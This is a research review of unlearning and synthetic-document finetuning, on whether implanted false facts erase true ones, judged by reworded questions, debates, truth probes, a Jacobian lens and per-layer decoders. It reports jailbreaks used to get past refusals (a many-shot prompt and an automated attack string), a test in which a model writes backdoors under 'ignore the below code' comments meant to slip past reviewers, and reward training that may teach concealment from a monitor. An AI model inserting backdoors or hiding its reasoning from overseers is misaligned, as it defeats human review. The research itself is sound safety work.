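Even for RMU, the good result may depend on the questions asked. Proud and Fram also applied 24 versions of RMU to geography. In the eight that edited the latest layer, the true answer came first only 47% to 60% of the time when they ranked candidates by how probable the model found each completed answer. When they instead asked a yes/no question about each candidate and ranked candidates by the probability of "Yes", the true answer came first for every fact in all eight. All 24 versions also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram were willing to accept. Jang and colleagues didn't try yes/no questions about single candidates. The two studies differ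 in too many ways to tell whether such questions would have recovered the biology too, or whether specialist biology is easier to remove than the names of capitals.

Proud and Fram write the standard that a defence has to meet as a maximum over question formats. Leaving out the part about attacks on the weights, it is

max over f in F of M_f(θ) ≤ τ

where M_f(θ) is the score of the model with weights θ in format f, and τ is the highest score that the developer will tolerate. One format that brings the answer back is enough to break the condition. But F contains only the formats that somebody has tried, and a developer can meet the standard simply by having thought of too few. Recognition in any format shows that knowledge survives, whereas failure in every format tried doesn't show deletion.

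### A second fact that carries the same information

An extreme way to reword a question is to ask about a different fact that settles the first one. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained very small language models, with 31 million parameters, on artificial facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. In one set-up, two of the relations always had the same value for any given subject, so if relation 1 was 0, relation 2 was also 0. The model learned this for about 170,000 subjects.

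They then retrained the model to give one fixed value for relation 1. This is counterfactual tuning, as this report uses the term, and because the new answer is the same for every subject, it reveals nothing about the true value. The model learned the new answers well, but when the retraining could change all the weights freely, relation 2 stayed almost entirely intact, and anyone could work out the old value of relation 1 from it. Restricting the retraining to low-rank updates, which are simpler changes to the weights, made the model forget more of relation 2 as well.

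Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the unrestricted retraining changed the model's output without removing the original information. Another explanation is that the model may have stored the two relations separately and lost only one of them. The information is still in the weights either way, so the difference hardly matters to someone who wants it removed, but the two explanations imply different things about what training does to a stored fact. These toy models are also much simpler than any model trained on ordinary text.

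### Training forgetting and refusal as separate goals

If refusal training leaves the answer in place, and suppression leaves the model with nothing sensible to write, a developer could combine the two. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. They tested it on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The facts to forget came from profiles of invented people, each with a photograph and a biography. The models had learned these profiles through fine-tuning shortly beforehand, and such facts may be easier to remove than ones learned in pretraining.

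Their method, FASD, adds up three losses. One suppresses the answer itself and leaves the surrounding words alone, so in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood" it acts only on "Jasper Norwood". For each token of the answer, let ρ be the log of its current probability minus the log of its probability before unlearning. The loss is

−(2/β) × Σ log σ(−βρ)

summed over the answer's tokens. Here σ is the squeezing function from the DPO loss and β is 0.4. This is the NPO loss, applied only to the answer.

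The refusal loss trains the model to imitate a frozen copy that has been told it knows nothing about the person. The method blocks the forgotten answer from the copy's predictions because the copy might otherwise complete a half-written name, causing the model to relearn it. The last loss preserves answers about other people. Without it, the model refused every question about them.

Chen and colleagues then put 120 four-option questions about the forgotten people to Qwen3-VL-8B twice, once letting the model decline and once allowing only a letter. For comparison, they tested the original model with each of two methods that don't change its weights, an instruction to say "I don't know" and a vector added to its activations to push it towards refusing ("steering").

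| Version of the model | Right answers when it may decline | Right answers when it must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67% | 64.17% |
| Original, instructed to say "I don't know" | 0% | 43.33% |
| Original, steered towards refusing | 0% | 45.83% |
| FASD | 5.00% | 15.83% |
| FASD without the suppression loss | 42.50% | 50.00% |
| FASD without the refusal loss | 53.33% | 58.33% |

The two versions that only refuse appear perfect in the middle column, but the last column shows that they still have the knowledge. FASD does much better, but its accuracy of 15.83% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model might have learned to avoid the right answer, in which case an attacker could look for the option it ranked last. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that the right answer ranked first, second, third and last for 15.83%, 30.00%, 30.00% and 24.17% of the questions.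 Always taking the second choice would score 30%, which is within the range expected from chance for 120 questions. When they reordered the options so that each answer appeared once in every position, accuracy was 27.71%, so much of the shortfall came from the order of the options.

The table also suggests that forgetting and refusal are less separate than the method's design implies. Suppression without the refusal loss lowered forced-choice accuracy only from 64% to 58%, and refusal learning without suppression lowered it to 50%. Only the combination brought it near chance, so the refusal loss must help make the answer hard to reach.

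Accuracy stayed below 4% when only the text of the questions was reworded, though refusals count as wrong in that test. Another test set in the benchmark combines reworded questions with altered versions of the photographs. On this set, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B got only 7.5% right after FASD, but Qwen3-VL-8B still got 40% right, compared with 60.83% before unlearning. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, scored 35.83%, slightly down from 41.67%. The larger Qwen model had evidently kept a fair amount of what it knew about these people, which had not shown up when it was forced to choose an answer with the original photographs.

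## Testing whether the model reasons from the false fact and defends it

A model that has learned to give 1949 as the WHO's founding year may only repeat that date. If someone asks how old the organization was in 2000, the model might still count from 1948. If someone objects that 1949 looks wrong, it might apologise and go back to the true year. Researchers check for this by setting tasks that depend on the false fact and by arguing with the model about it. They designed these tests to measure the new belief, so passing them is only indirect evidence about whether the old one was deleted.

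### Writing a world around the false fact

Most of this research uses SDF. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the steps. They begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. In one of these worlds, bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake and use frozen butter, whereas real recipes call for about 350°F and butter at room temperature. A language model then does the rest of the writing:

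1. It condenses the description into a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it.
3. It turns each type into several specific ideas for documents.
4. It writes a number of documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing leftovers such as "[Name here]" and any statement of the true fact.

The researchers fine-tune the target model on the results, usually about 40,000 documents, as if they were more pretraining text.

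Wang and colleagues at first credited the rewriting in step 5 with a large improvement. In June 2025 they added a correction saying that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted that context. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues later found that documents work better when they agree with the universe context and state its content directly, and that realism matters much less. It made no difference whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

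By "belief", Wang and colleagues mean only that a model behaves consistently with a claim in many contexts. They measure it in four ways.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question with four options, one of them the false fact; the true fact may be missing | Choosing the false fact |
| MCQ Distinguish | A question with the true and false facts as options | Choosing the false fact |
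| Open-Ended Belief | An open question on the subject | A reply that a second language model judges closer to the false fact than to the true one |
| Generative Distinguish | Descriptions of both worlds, and a request to reason about which is more likely to be real | Deciding for the false world |

The researchers tested twelve false facts in three groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, for example that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway instead of the $500 billion Stargate. The second contradicted real events the model could have read about, such as the fact that Saudi Arabia was the only bidder for the 2034 football World Cup. The third group was absurd, for example that gravity follows a different law or that the answer to a sum depends on where you work it out.

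Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and several other models adopted all but the most implausible of these facts. Generative Distinguish was the hardest test, and scores on it fell steadily from the first group to the third. The scores for open questions exclude refusals, which were common on questions about recent events. The original models declined about half of those questions, and the retrained models declined about a fifth.

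Wang and colleagues also tried putting the false universe context into the system prompt (the instructions given to a model before a conversation) without changing the weights. For the more plausible facts, this scored as well as SDF or better. A prompt cannot delete anything from the weights, so a model can do well on these tests with its original knowledge intact.

### False instructions behind a jailbreak

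In an unlearning experiment in the same post, Wang and colleagues trained models on false information about making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a high-security biology laboratory. The models still refused requests for help with these tasks. To get past the refusals, the researchers used a prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models then gave the false information almost every time, such as describing a Molotov cocktail as a jar of orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves.

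A second attack searched automatically for a string of text that would make the model comply. It worked on the retrained models, which gave the false information every time, but failed on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. The retrained models' answers therefore couldn't be compared with the original's, and the retraining may have made the refusals easier to bypass.

Proud and Fram's geography models, which were also trained to give false answers if their refusals were bypassed, did worse, but their test supplied candidate answers. A jailbreak only gets the model to answer an open question, and SDF should do best on open questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still pick out a correct procedure from several wrong ones.

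An attacker would also notice that orange juice doesn't burn, and could try another approach. Wang and colleagues raise this kind of problem when they ask whether malicious users could cross-check a model's answers or draw out the knowledge in some other way. They also suggest a stricter test, which is to train the model to tell its true facts from its implanted ones. Roger, who co-wrote the post, favours this test too.

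### Tasks that depend on the false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested SDF on 24 false facts, implanting them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used Wang and colleagues' three grades of plausibility and added a fourth for "subtle" technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. They trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short marker that the model was given as input but not trained to predict. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to mention the false fact in unrelated conversations.

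They compared SDF with prompting and knowledge editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best one. For knowledge editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME.

The first tests check whether a model uses the false fact when nobody has mentioned it. For the 450°F cake, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven. They also asked about safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, and for a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several guessed quantities) of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so the false temperature should affect the estimate. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers dropped ambiguous replies.

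SDF and prompting both did well, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Models given false facts by the first two methods used them in practical tasks, except for the egregious ones, and in reasoning several steps removed from the fact itself. For instance, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

One of the 24 facts was the false claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked each model whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The SDF model and the prompted model both answered yes and cited the invented research. The edited model discussed both sides without mentioning the research.

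The Fermi estimate for this fact is harder to interpret. The question was how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from programmes that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million, and the other two models' were both around $23 million. Most of the gap came from assuming 68 students per programme instead of 20 or 25, and from adding $12.7 million for research partnerships, neither of which follows from anything about Fibonacci. The SDF model's reply did give the invented research as a reason for the growth of such programmes. The judge scored how well the reply fitted the false fact, so a model could pass by mentioning the fact in an estimate that didn't depend on it.

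Training on more varied documents greatly improved the model's use of the false fact in indirect questions but made little difference to direct ones. Slocum and colleagues tested this by changing how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At the lowest setting, the documents were just paraphrases of the universe context. Wang and colleagues had found paraphrases almost as good as varied documents, but they used Generative Distinguish, which shows the model the false fact and so can't test whether the model would use it unprompted.

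### Why AlphaEdit failed

Like ROME, AlphaEdit swaps one object for another in each edit, but a universe context is several paragraphs long. So Slocum and colleagues split the context into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit, for example changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

They could not find a good length for these edits. One of their facts concerned a Kansas vote on an abortion amendment. An edit to "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits about the same vote. A longer sentence identifies the amendment but ties the new value to that particular wording and not to the subject alone. This happens because the edit stores the value under a key that, as in ROME, comes from the activations at the last token of the subject, which also reflect everything earlier in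 the sentence. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently help.

This failure shows that many separate edits don't produce a coherent change in what the model treats as true. AlphaEdit may still be good at replacing a single date, since it was built for an easier task than this one.

### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion rights from the state constitution. In Slocum and colleagues' false version, it passed by 52% to 48%. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model and the edited model gave the true result, but the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. Across all the facts, this instruction lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly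 and the prompted models' scores a lot.

The researchers also showed the models a passage containing the false result, explained that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model pointed out that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model made a muddled objection to a detail about when a ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

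In the debates, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, tried for four turns to persuade the first that its fact was false. Prompted models often gave in. SDF models usually held their position, except on some of the egregious facts, and defended it with details from their training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The opponent's arguments were sometimes weak. In the Kansas debate, it began by arguing that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such quick legal effects, which challenges the story's plausibility but doesn't point to the real result.

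Evidence reduced belief in the false fact more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true version. However, for most kinds of fact, a model that had never received SDF moved about as far toward the false version when the search returned the false account. So the test mainly measures how readily these models accept what they find in a document. It can't show whether the true fact was still in the weights, because the search result supplies it.

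Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would expose a false belief, using six of the facts and Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to imagine it had anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case they also told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. Once the model had settled on the true or false version early in its reasoning, it switched at most 10% of the time. When it did switch, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

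They studied reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, because after that the model only repeated itself. They suggest that training had never given it a reason to question its own beliefs. A model with more practice at checking itself might do better.

### The false law of gravity and the hot oven

Under the real law, the gravitational force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

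F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In the false version, r³ replaces r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth. After SDF, Wang and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem. When it saw descriptions of both laws and had to choose, it recognised that gravity does not follow a cube law. Slocum and colleagues report the same split, with a model that used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when they asked for a critique of a text containing it.

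The critique is the more informative test because the text to criticise contains only the false law, so the model has to draw the objection from its own weights. In Generative Distinguish, the prompt includes the true law, and the model only has to choose it.

If training had deleted the true law, the model should have had no basis for objecting. The results are easier to explain as a correction behaviour, in which the model still holds the square law, has learned to replace it with the cube law when solving problems, and doesn't do so when the prompt raises the question of what is true. Another possibility is that the model lost the law itself and worked it out again from related knowledge. For example, planets could not keep stable orbits under a cube law, and models are trained on a great deal of text about orbits. On a strict definition, this would still not be deletion, because the weights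 would contain enough to recover the answer.

In one of its longer reasoning traces for the cake example, Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F, the true figure, is common advice for baking a cake. It then considered both temperatures and chose the false one, 450°F, treating it much like a correction to the true figure.

This evidence isn't conclusive either. The training documents might have mentioned 350°F as a common mistake. The rewriting step is supposed to remove statements of the true fact, but Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. A document that presents 450°F as surprising may well mention what people usually expect. The model's written reasoning also doesn't have to match the computation that produced its answer.

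Wang and colleagues found a third case, in which a model acted on a claim that it judged to be false. They gave the model a system prompt telling it to hide backdoors, or secret ways in, when writing code for users. They also used SDF to implant the claim that human reviewers always skip any code under a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost never accepted this claim on Generative Distinguish, yet it sometimes wrote such comments in its code.

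### What a deep belief implies about the old fact

Most of these tests measure whether the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. But whether training deleted the fact depends on whether the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than other wrong answers. Suppose two models give the following invented probabilities for the right temperature for baking a cake.

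| Model | 450°F | 350°F | 325°F | 375°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both models almost always answer 450°F, and both could write code for an oven that heats to 450°F and defend that temperature in a debate. But if a tester removes 450°F from the list of answers, model A chooses 350°F nine times out of ten, while model B chooses it one time in three, the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that model A still has the true answer, but gives no sign that model B does. Wang and colleagues' four tests could not distinguish the two models, because the false answer is always available in those tests.

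We can learn more about whether a model still knows the true fact when its belief in the false one is shallow than when it is deep. If the model abandons the false version under pressure and gives the true one without help, as the edited model did with the Kansas vote, it must have kept the true one, or at least enough to reconstruct it. If it never abandons the false version, the true one may be gone, or the model may still have it but always give the false one instead.

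This matters most for the plausible facts, where SDF did best. Slocum and colleagues could predict its success fairly well from the probability the original model gave the false answer (r² near 0.6 for most of their measures, where 1 is perfect prediction). Perhaps little training text supported the true version of these facts, so new documents could overwrite it. Or perhaps the original text left a weak memory that the new documents easily outweigh. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are a separate line of evidence.

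### Belief or pretence

A model could also score well on these tests by pretending. Slocum and colleagues checked this by instructing a model in its system prompt to act as if a false fact were true. It did well on open questions and on MCQ Distinguish, so those tests can't separate belief from pretence. Its score dropped when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The SDF models' scores did not drop in the same way.

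They also put the models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm, reasoning that a model trained to avoid harm would stop pretending when someone could get hurt. The pretending model often did stop, but SDF models kept to the false version much more often on the subtle facts and the recent events.

This is good evidence that SDF produces something different from obeying an instruction to pretend, but weaker evidence that the model didn't learn to pretend during fine-tuning. The prompted model has the instruction in its context and can disregard it, whereas a model that had learned a role in fine-tuning would have no such text to refer to.

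Slocum and colleagues tried to train a role of this kind by fine-tuning a model on conversations that each began with a false universe context, a statement that this context was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed that introduction for testing, the model no longer went along with the false facts. Their explanation is that training had changed how the model plays a part but not its ordinary answers.

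By contrast, when the documents were labelled as false, the models still came to believe all but the egregious facts about as strongly as before. The researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document explaining that it was there to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified which parts were untrue. The models understood the notices, since they could identify the documents as false when asked, but they didn't apply that understanding during training. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the method, made no difference either.

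This complicates the interpretation of an experiment in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, which trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The trained model acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true, but much less so when acting on it would harm the user. Giving the model the same information in its prompt had no such effect. The trained model may have been acting out a description of itself, or it may have absorbed the claim and ignored the statement that it was false, as Slocum and colleagues' models did. The sensitivity to harm fits the first explanation better, because Slocum and colleagues' SDF models mostly kept to plausible false facts even when these were harmful.

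Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has predicted that implanted beliefs will be brittle. Kulveit thinks the false facts may exist only in a surface layer of the model's responses, while deeper down the model probably still tracks which documents sounded artificial. Kulveit compares this to Soviet party members, who knew the official claims and repeated them on the right occasions without necessarily believing them. Sam Marks, who worked on both SDF studies, replied that the comparison doesn't fit the training, because researchers train the model on documents that look like web pages, without rewarding it for repeating the claims, and the beliefs then turn up in its conversations. Marks added that even when researchers tell the models about the technique and ask what is actually true, the models can't pick out the false facts.

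Kulveit and Marks agree that experiments will have to settle this. Kulveit expects models to get better at doubting what they have learned, and Marks accepts that either outcome is possible.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments partly support Marks. The researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some models trained with a basic version of SDF named the right subject. But they named it about as often when the researchers described the new information as true, so they had noticed which subject their training focused on, but not that the information was false. After the researchers added the web pages and the marker, models could rarely name the subject in a single reply.

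They did better in a four-turn conversation with a second model that helped them search. Asking whether they held any surprising beliefs also worked, probably because the documents had so often described the false fact as surprising. These methods find only the false fact, not the true one, but someone who learns that the 450°F figure was planted can ignore it and see which other answer the model prefers.

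### Reaching the old fact from another direction

SDF studies follow the consequences of the false fact. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a benchmark that tests whether related questions still lead to the true fact. The benchmark is built from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between things. For a fact such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize", it has a direct question, some rewordings, and an inverse question that starts from the prize and asks for the person. It also has questions that need two or three linked facts, such as which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize.

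They trained models to forget using only the direct questions, then tested them on the other questions. Their score is the share of the right answer's wording that appears in the model's reply. The table gives this score for Llama-3-8B. Lower numbers mean more forgetting, which is the goal in every column except the last. The last column covers facts the model should keep.

| Version of the model | Direct questions | Inverse questions | Questions with two or three steps | Facts to keep |
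|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.6% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 72.8% |
| NPO | 36.5% | 79.1% | 59.4% | 93.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 51.3% | 71.1% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| NEDS | 0% | 27.5% | 0% | 69.8% |

NPO, the suppression method, removed most of the answer to direct questions but only a little of the answer to inverse ones. It trains the model to give the prize a lower probability after a question about the person, but never trains it on producing the person's name after a question about the prize. The toy models in the previous section similarly kept a second fact that carried the same information.

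AlphaEdit had the same weakness, even though editing methods are designed for single facts like these. It also lost a good deal of what it should have kept.

NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, combines the NPO loss with training on up to ten closely related facts for each fact to be forgotten, so that the model keeps the related ones. It did far better than the other methods, but the model still produced over a quarter of the answers' wording when asked the inverse questions. In another model, Mistral-7B, the share of wording recovered through inverse questions fell only from 63.6% to 43.8%, even though the share for direct questions was zero.

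The scores measure wording, not knowledge, so some are hard to interpret. NPO raised the score on facts the model was meant to keep from 72.8% to 93.8%. Training a model to forget can't have taught it that many new facts, so it probably changed how the model phrases its answers. A score of zero means the reply lacks the right words, which could result from a confident false answer as easily as from real ignorance.

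## Looking for the true fact inside the model

A model computes activations before it produces a reply, so researchers can examine the activations instead of relying on the reply. Suppose a model has learned to say that the WHO was founded in 1949, when the correct year is 1948. Researchers could check whether its activations show that it treats 1949 as true, or whether 1948 can still be recovered from them. Only the second check gives direct evidence about deletion, because a model can treat 1949 as true while its weights still hold 1948.

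Finding that the model marks 1948 as false isn't conclusive either, since it should also mark 1947 and 1950 as false. As with the model's replies, the test is whether 1948 stands out from the other wrong years.

### How a truth probe works

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own activations, a list of up to several thousand numbers per token. To build a truth probe, researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false and record the activations h at the last token of each. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

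p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds w by adjusting it until the predictions fit. A "mass-mean" probe takes a shortcut and sets w to the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones. In both cases w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a new statement lies along it.

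Slocum and colleagues trained probes of the first kind on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 statements that put real things into right or wrong categories, such as calling a Colombian airline a company or an artist. They then tested the probes on multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. Each question had one true and one false option, and the probes read the activations once with the true option filled in as the answer and once with the false one. They measured how often a probe marked the false option as true and the true option as false.

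After SDF, the probe got most questions backwards, marking the true version as false, except on the most egregious false facts. It did the same when the researchers only put the false fact in the prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged. A backwards reading therefore can't be evidence of deletion. A system prompt warning the model that it had learned something false moved the readings back towards the truth more for prompted models than for SDF models.

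One possible explanation is that the probe was trained on answers to multiple-choice questions, so its direction may track which answer the model would give in the current context. Slocum and colleagues also tried statements written as ordinary conversation. The probe favoured the implanted facts less strongly in this format, but it often favoured the false version even in the model that had not been trained on it, so we can learn little from this format.

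### A probe that hunts for planted facts

An ordinary truth probe is not trained on implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues next looked for any direction that would distinguish the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe on statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The training labels marked which of the other implanted facts were false. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting material the model had learned from synthetic documents.

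This probe still separated most of the false facts from true statements. It missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before then.

The misses on later events aren't evidence about deletion, because the model had never learned a true version to replace. The five earlier events, including the Kansas vote, are more relevant, since the model could have read about what really happened. But even for the three that got past the probe, the result shows only that the false version looks like ordinary knowledge, not what happened to the true one.

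Slocum and colleagues also warn that a model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can separate from true statements, because training can leave traces unrelated to truth. When they left implanted true facts out of the probe's training data, the probe could also use signs of synthetic documents, and it detected more of the earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the stricter kind of probe relies on. This tool breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. Some of the features that counted against a statement made sense for a truth probe, such as those for conspiracy theories and false claims about geography. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. Features for normal or conventional things counted in a statement's favour. Slocum and colleagues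 suspect this is because the synthetic documents have a surprised tone.

Roger's proposal to hide true facts among false ones depends on the two being indistinguishable inside the model, but most of these false facts were distinguishable. Whether the model disbelieves them matters little for this purpose. Someone who had the weights and knew some of the planted facts could train a probe on those and use it to sort the rest. The leave-one-out design comes close to that attack, because it tested the probe on subjects left out of its training. Slocum and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might use the same differences to work out which of its own beliefs to doubt.

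### Beliefs next to the implanted one

If a false fact has replaced a true one inside the model, it should also change how the model judges related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post, reports probe experiments on this with two Llama-3 models, of three billion and eight billion parameters. The author implanted three egregious false facts: the hot oven, the claim that the answer to a sum depends on where you are, and a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, supposedly discovered in 2024. For each one, the author tested 20 statements that the false fact would make more likely, for example that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A mass-mean probe at the middle layer gave each statement a score from 0 to 1.

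In the smaller model, the score for the baking claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average for related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the score for the baking claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for related statements stayed at about 0.46. The claim about sums did spread to related statements in the larger model. Their average rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and the average for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28. Scores for unrelated statements changed less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

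If the statements around a true fact keep their old scores, the model may still have enough information to rebuild that fact. But the scores are only a rough guide, since the probe gave the invented planet a score of 0.85 in the larger model before any training.

Training on false facts also made true and false statements harder to separate in general. In the larger model, simple truths had averaged 0.90 and simple falsehoods 0.02, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts, and stayed small when the author fitted a new probe to the retrained model. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged. The post attributes the loss to the facts being false, but training on ordinary maths problems reduced the gap to 0.75, a larger drop than the baking documents caused, so some of the loss may come from any large change of subject matter.

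A general blurring of this kind would also help explain why statements with scores near 0 or 1 moved the most, usually towards the middle. It can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated statements didn't show this pattern.

### Looking for the word "false"

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger looked for words inside the model, rather than the single number a truth probe gives. They wanted one model that would believe any false fact they gave it, because ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start. Then they filled that field with a false fact the model had never trained on and questioned the model about it.

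A reply counted as belief if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to check whether the model still represented the fact as false. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens multiplies a middle layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would change the final one, then applies the model's last step. This produces a list of words that the middle layer's activations point towards, including words that never appear in the reply. They measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and similar words came up, along with Chinese equivalents that Qwen tends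 to use.

In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the field held a false fact than when it held none. A model trained with ordinary SDF showed few of them for its own implanted fact but many for other false facts. The model trained with the marked field showed no more of them for a false fact than for a true one.

This last result is strong evidence that a model can show no sign of disbelief and still know the true fact. The model had never trained on the falsehood it was reading, and its scores on general benchmarks hadn't dropped, so it very probably still had the true version in its weights. Yet the lens showed no sign of a conflict. An SDF model that shows no sign of one may also have kept the old fact.

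### Why training against a measure weakens it

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote that it was relying on "the provided facts". Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove such mentions with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A second model read each reply, including the written reasoning. It gave a reward of 1 if the reply acted on the false fact without saying where the fact came from, and 0 otherwise.

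The belief rate went up, as it was bound to, because it measures nearly the same thing as the reward. A model can earn that reward by coming to believe the false fact or just by learning not to mention where the fact came from, and the belief rate is the same in both cases. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes their belief scores harder to trust, although they measured belief on different kinds of question from those used in training. The scores also give some reason for doubt, because the extra training slightly lowered the belief rate on questions worded as if the true fact were correct, even though it helped the model hold its position when a user pushed back.

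The reward didn't use the lens, so the lens remains a more independent check, and its readings stayed low after the extra training. If a developer rewarded low lens readings directly, they would lose that check too, because the model might learn to represent falsity in a way that the lens doesn't detect. The lens is already somewhat exposed to this problem, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to the original model and then used it on retrained ones.

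### Reading the old answer from each layer

To find out whether a model still has the original answer, researchers have to try to recover it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* by training a separate text decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's last step, which turns activations into words. They then trained it to produce the forgotten answers from its layer's activations, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Because the decoder writes free text, it can recover more than a probe that only picks from a list.

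One test question, drawn from a set of BBC news articles, asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. Three unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28, a few layers before the end, gave 2005 for all three. These models had received suppression training, not counterfactual tuning, but their replies alone would have looked the same, because each model confidently gave a wrong year.

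The pattern held across three benchmarks. On questions about invented authors, nearly every method left more of the answers readable in the layers than in the replies. On the news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the original wording, but the decoders recovered much of it. On the WMDP biology questions, which the researchers rewrote to need free-text answers, RMU did better than two suppression methods by the usual multiple-choice score, but the decoders recovered more from it.

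Reisizadeh and colleagues also show mathematically how a fact can sit in the activations without affecting the output. The model's last step computes a score for every token, W·R + b, where R stands for the final activations and W and b are fixed. It then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises every score by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, so anything the model stores along v is invisible in its replies. More generally, the information that reaches the output through v is at most

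ε² × Var(μ)

where ε measures how unevenly v affects the scores, and Var(μ) is how much the average position along v varies between answers. If ε is zero, nothing gets through, however much information R contains. This proves that a model could hide an answer in this way, but only experiments can show that unlearning does it.

A trained decoder may have learned the answers from its own training. To guard against this, Reisizadeh and colleagues train each decoder on 80% of the forgotten questions and score it on the other 20%. For example, a decoder that has never seen the O'Grady question can't have memorised 2005 as its answer.

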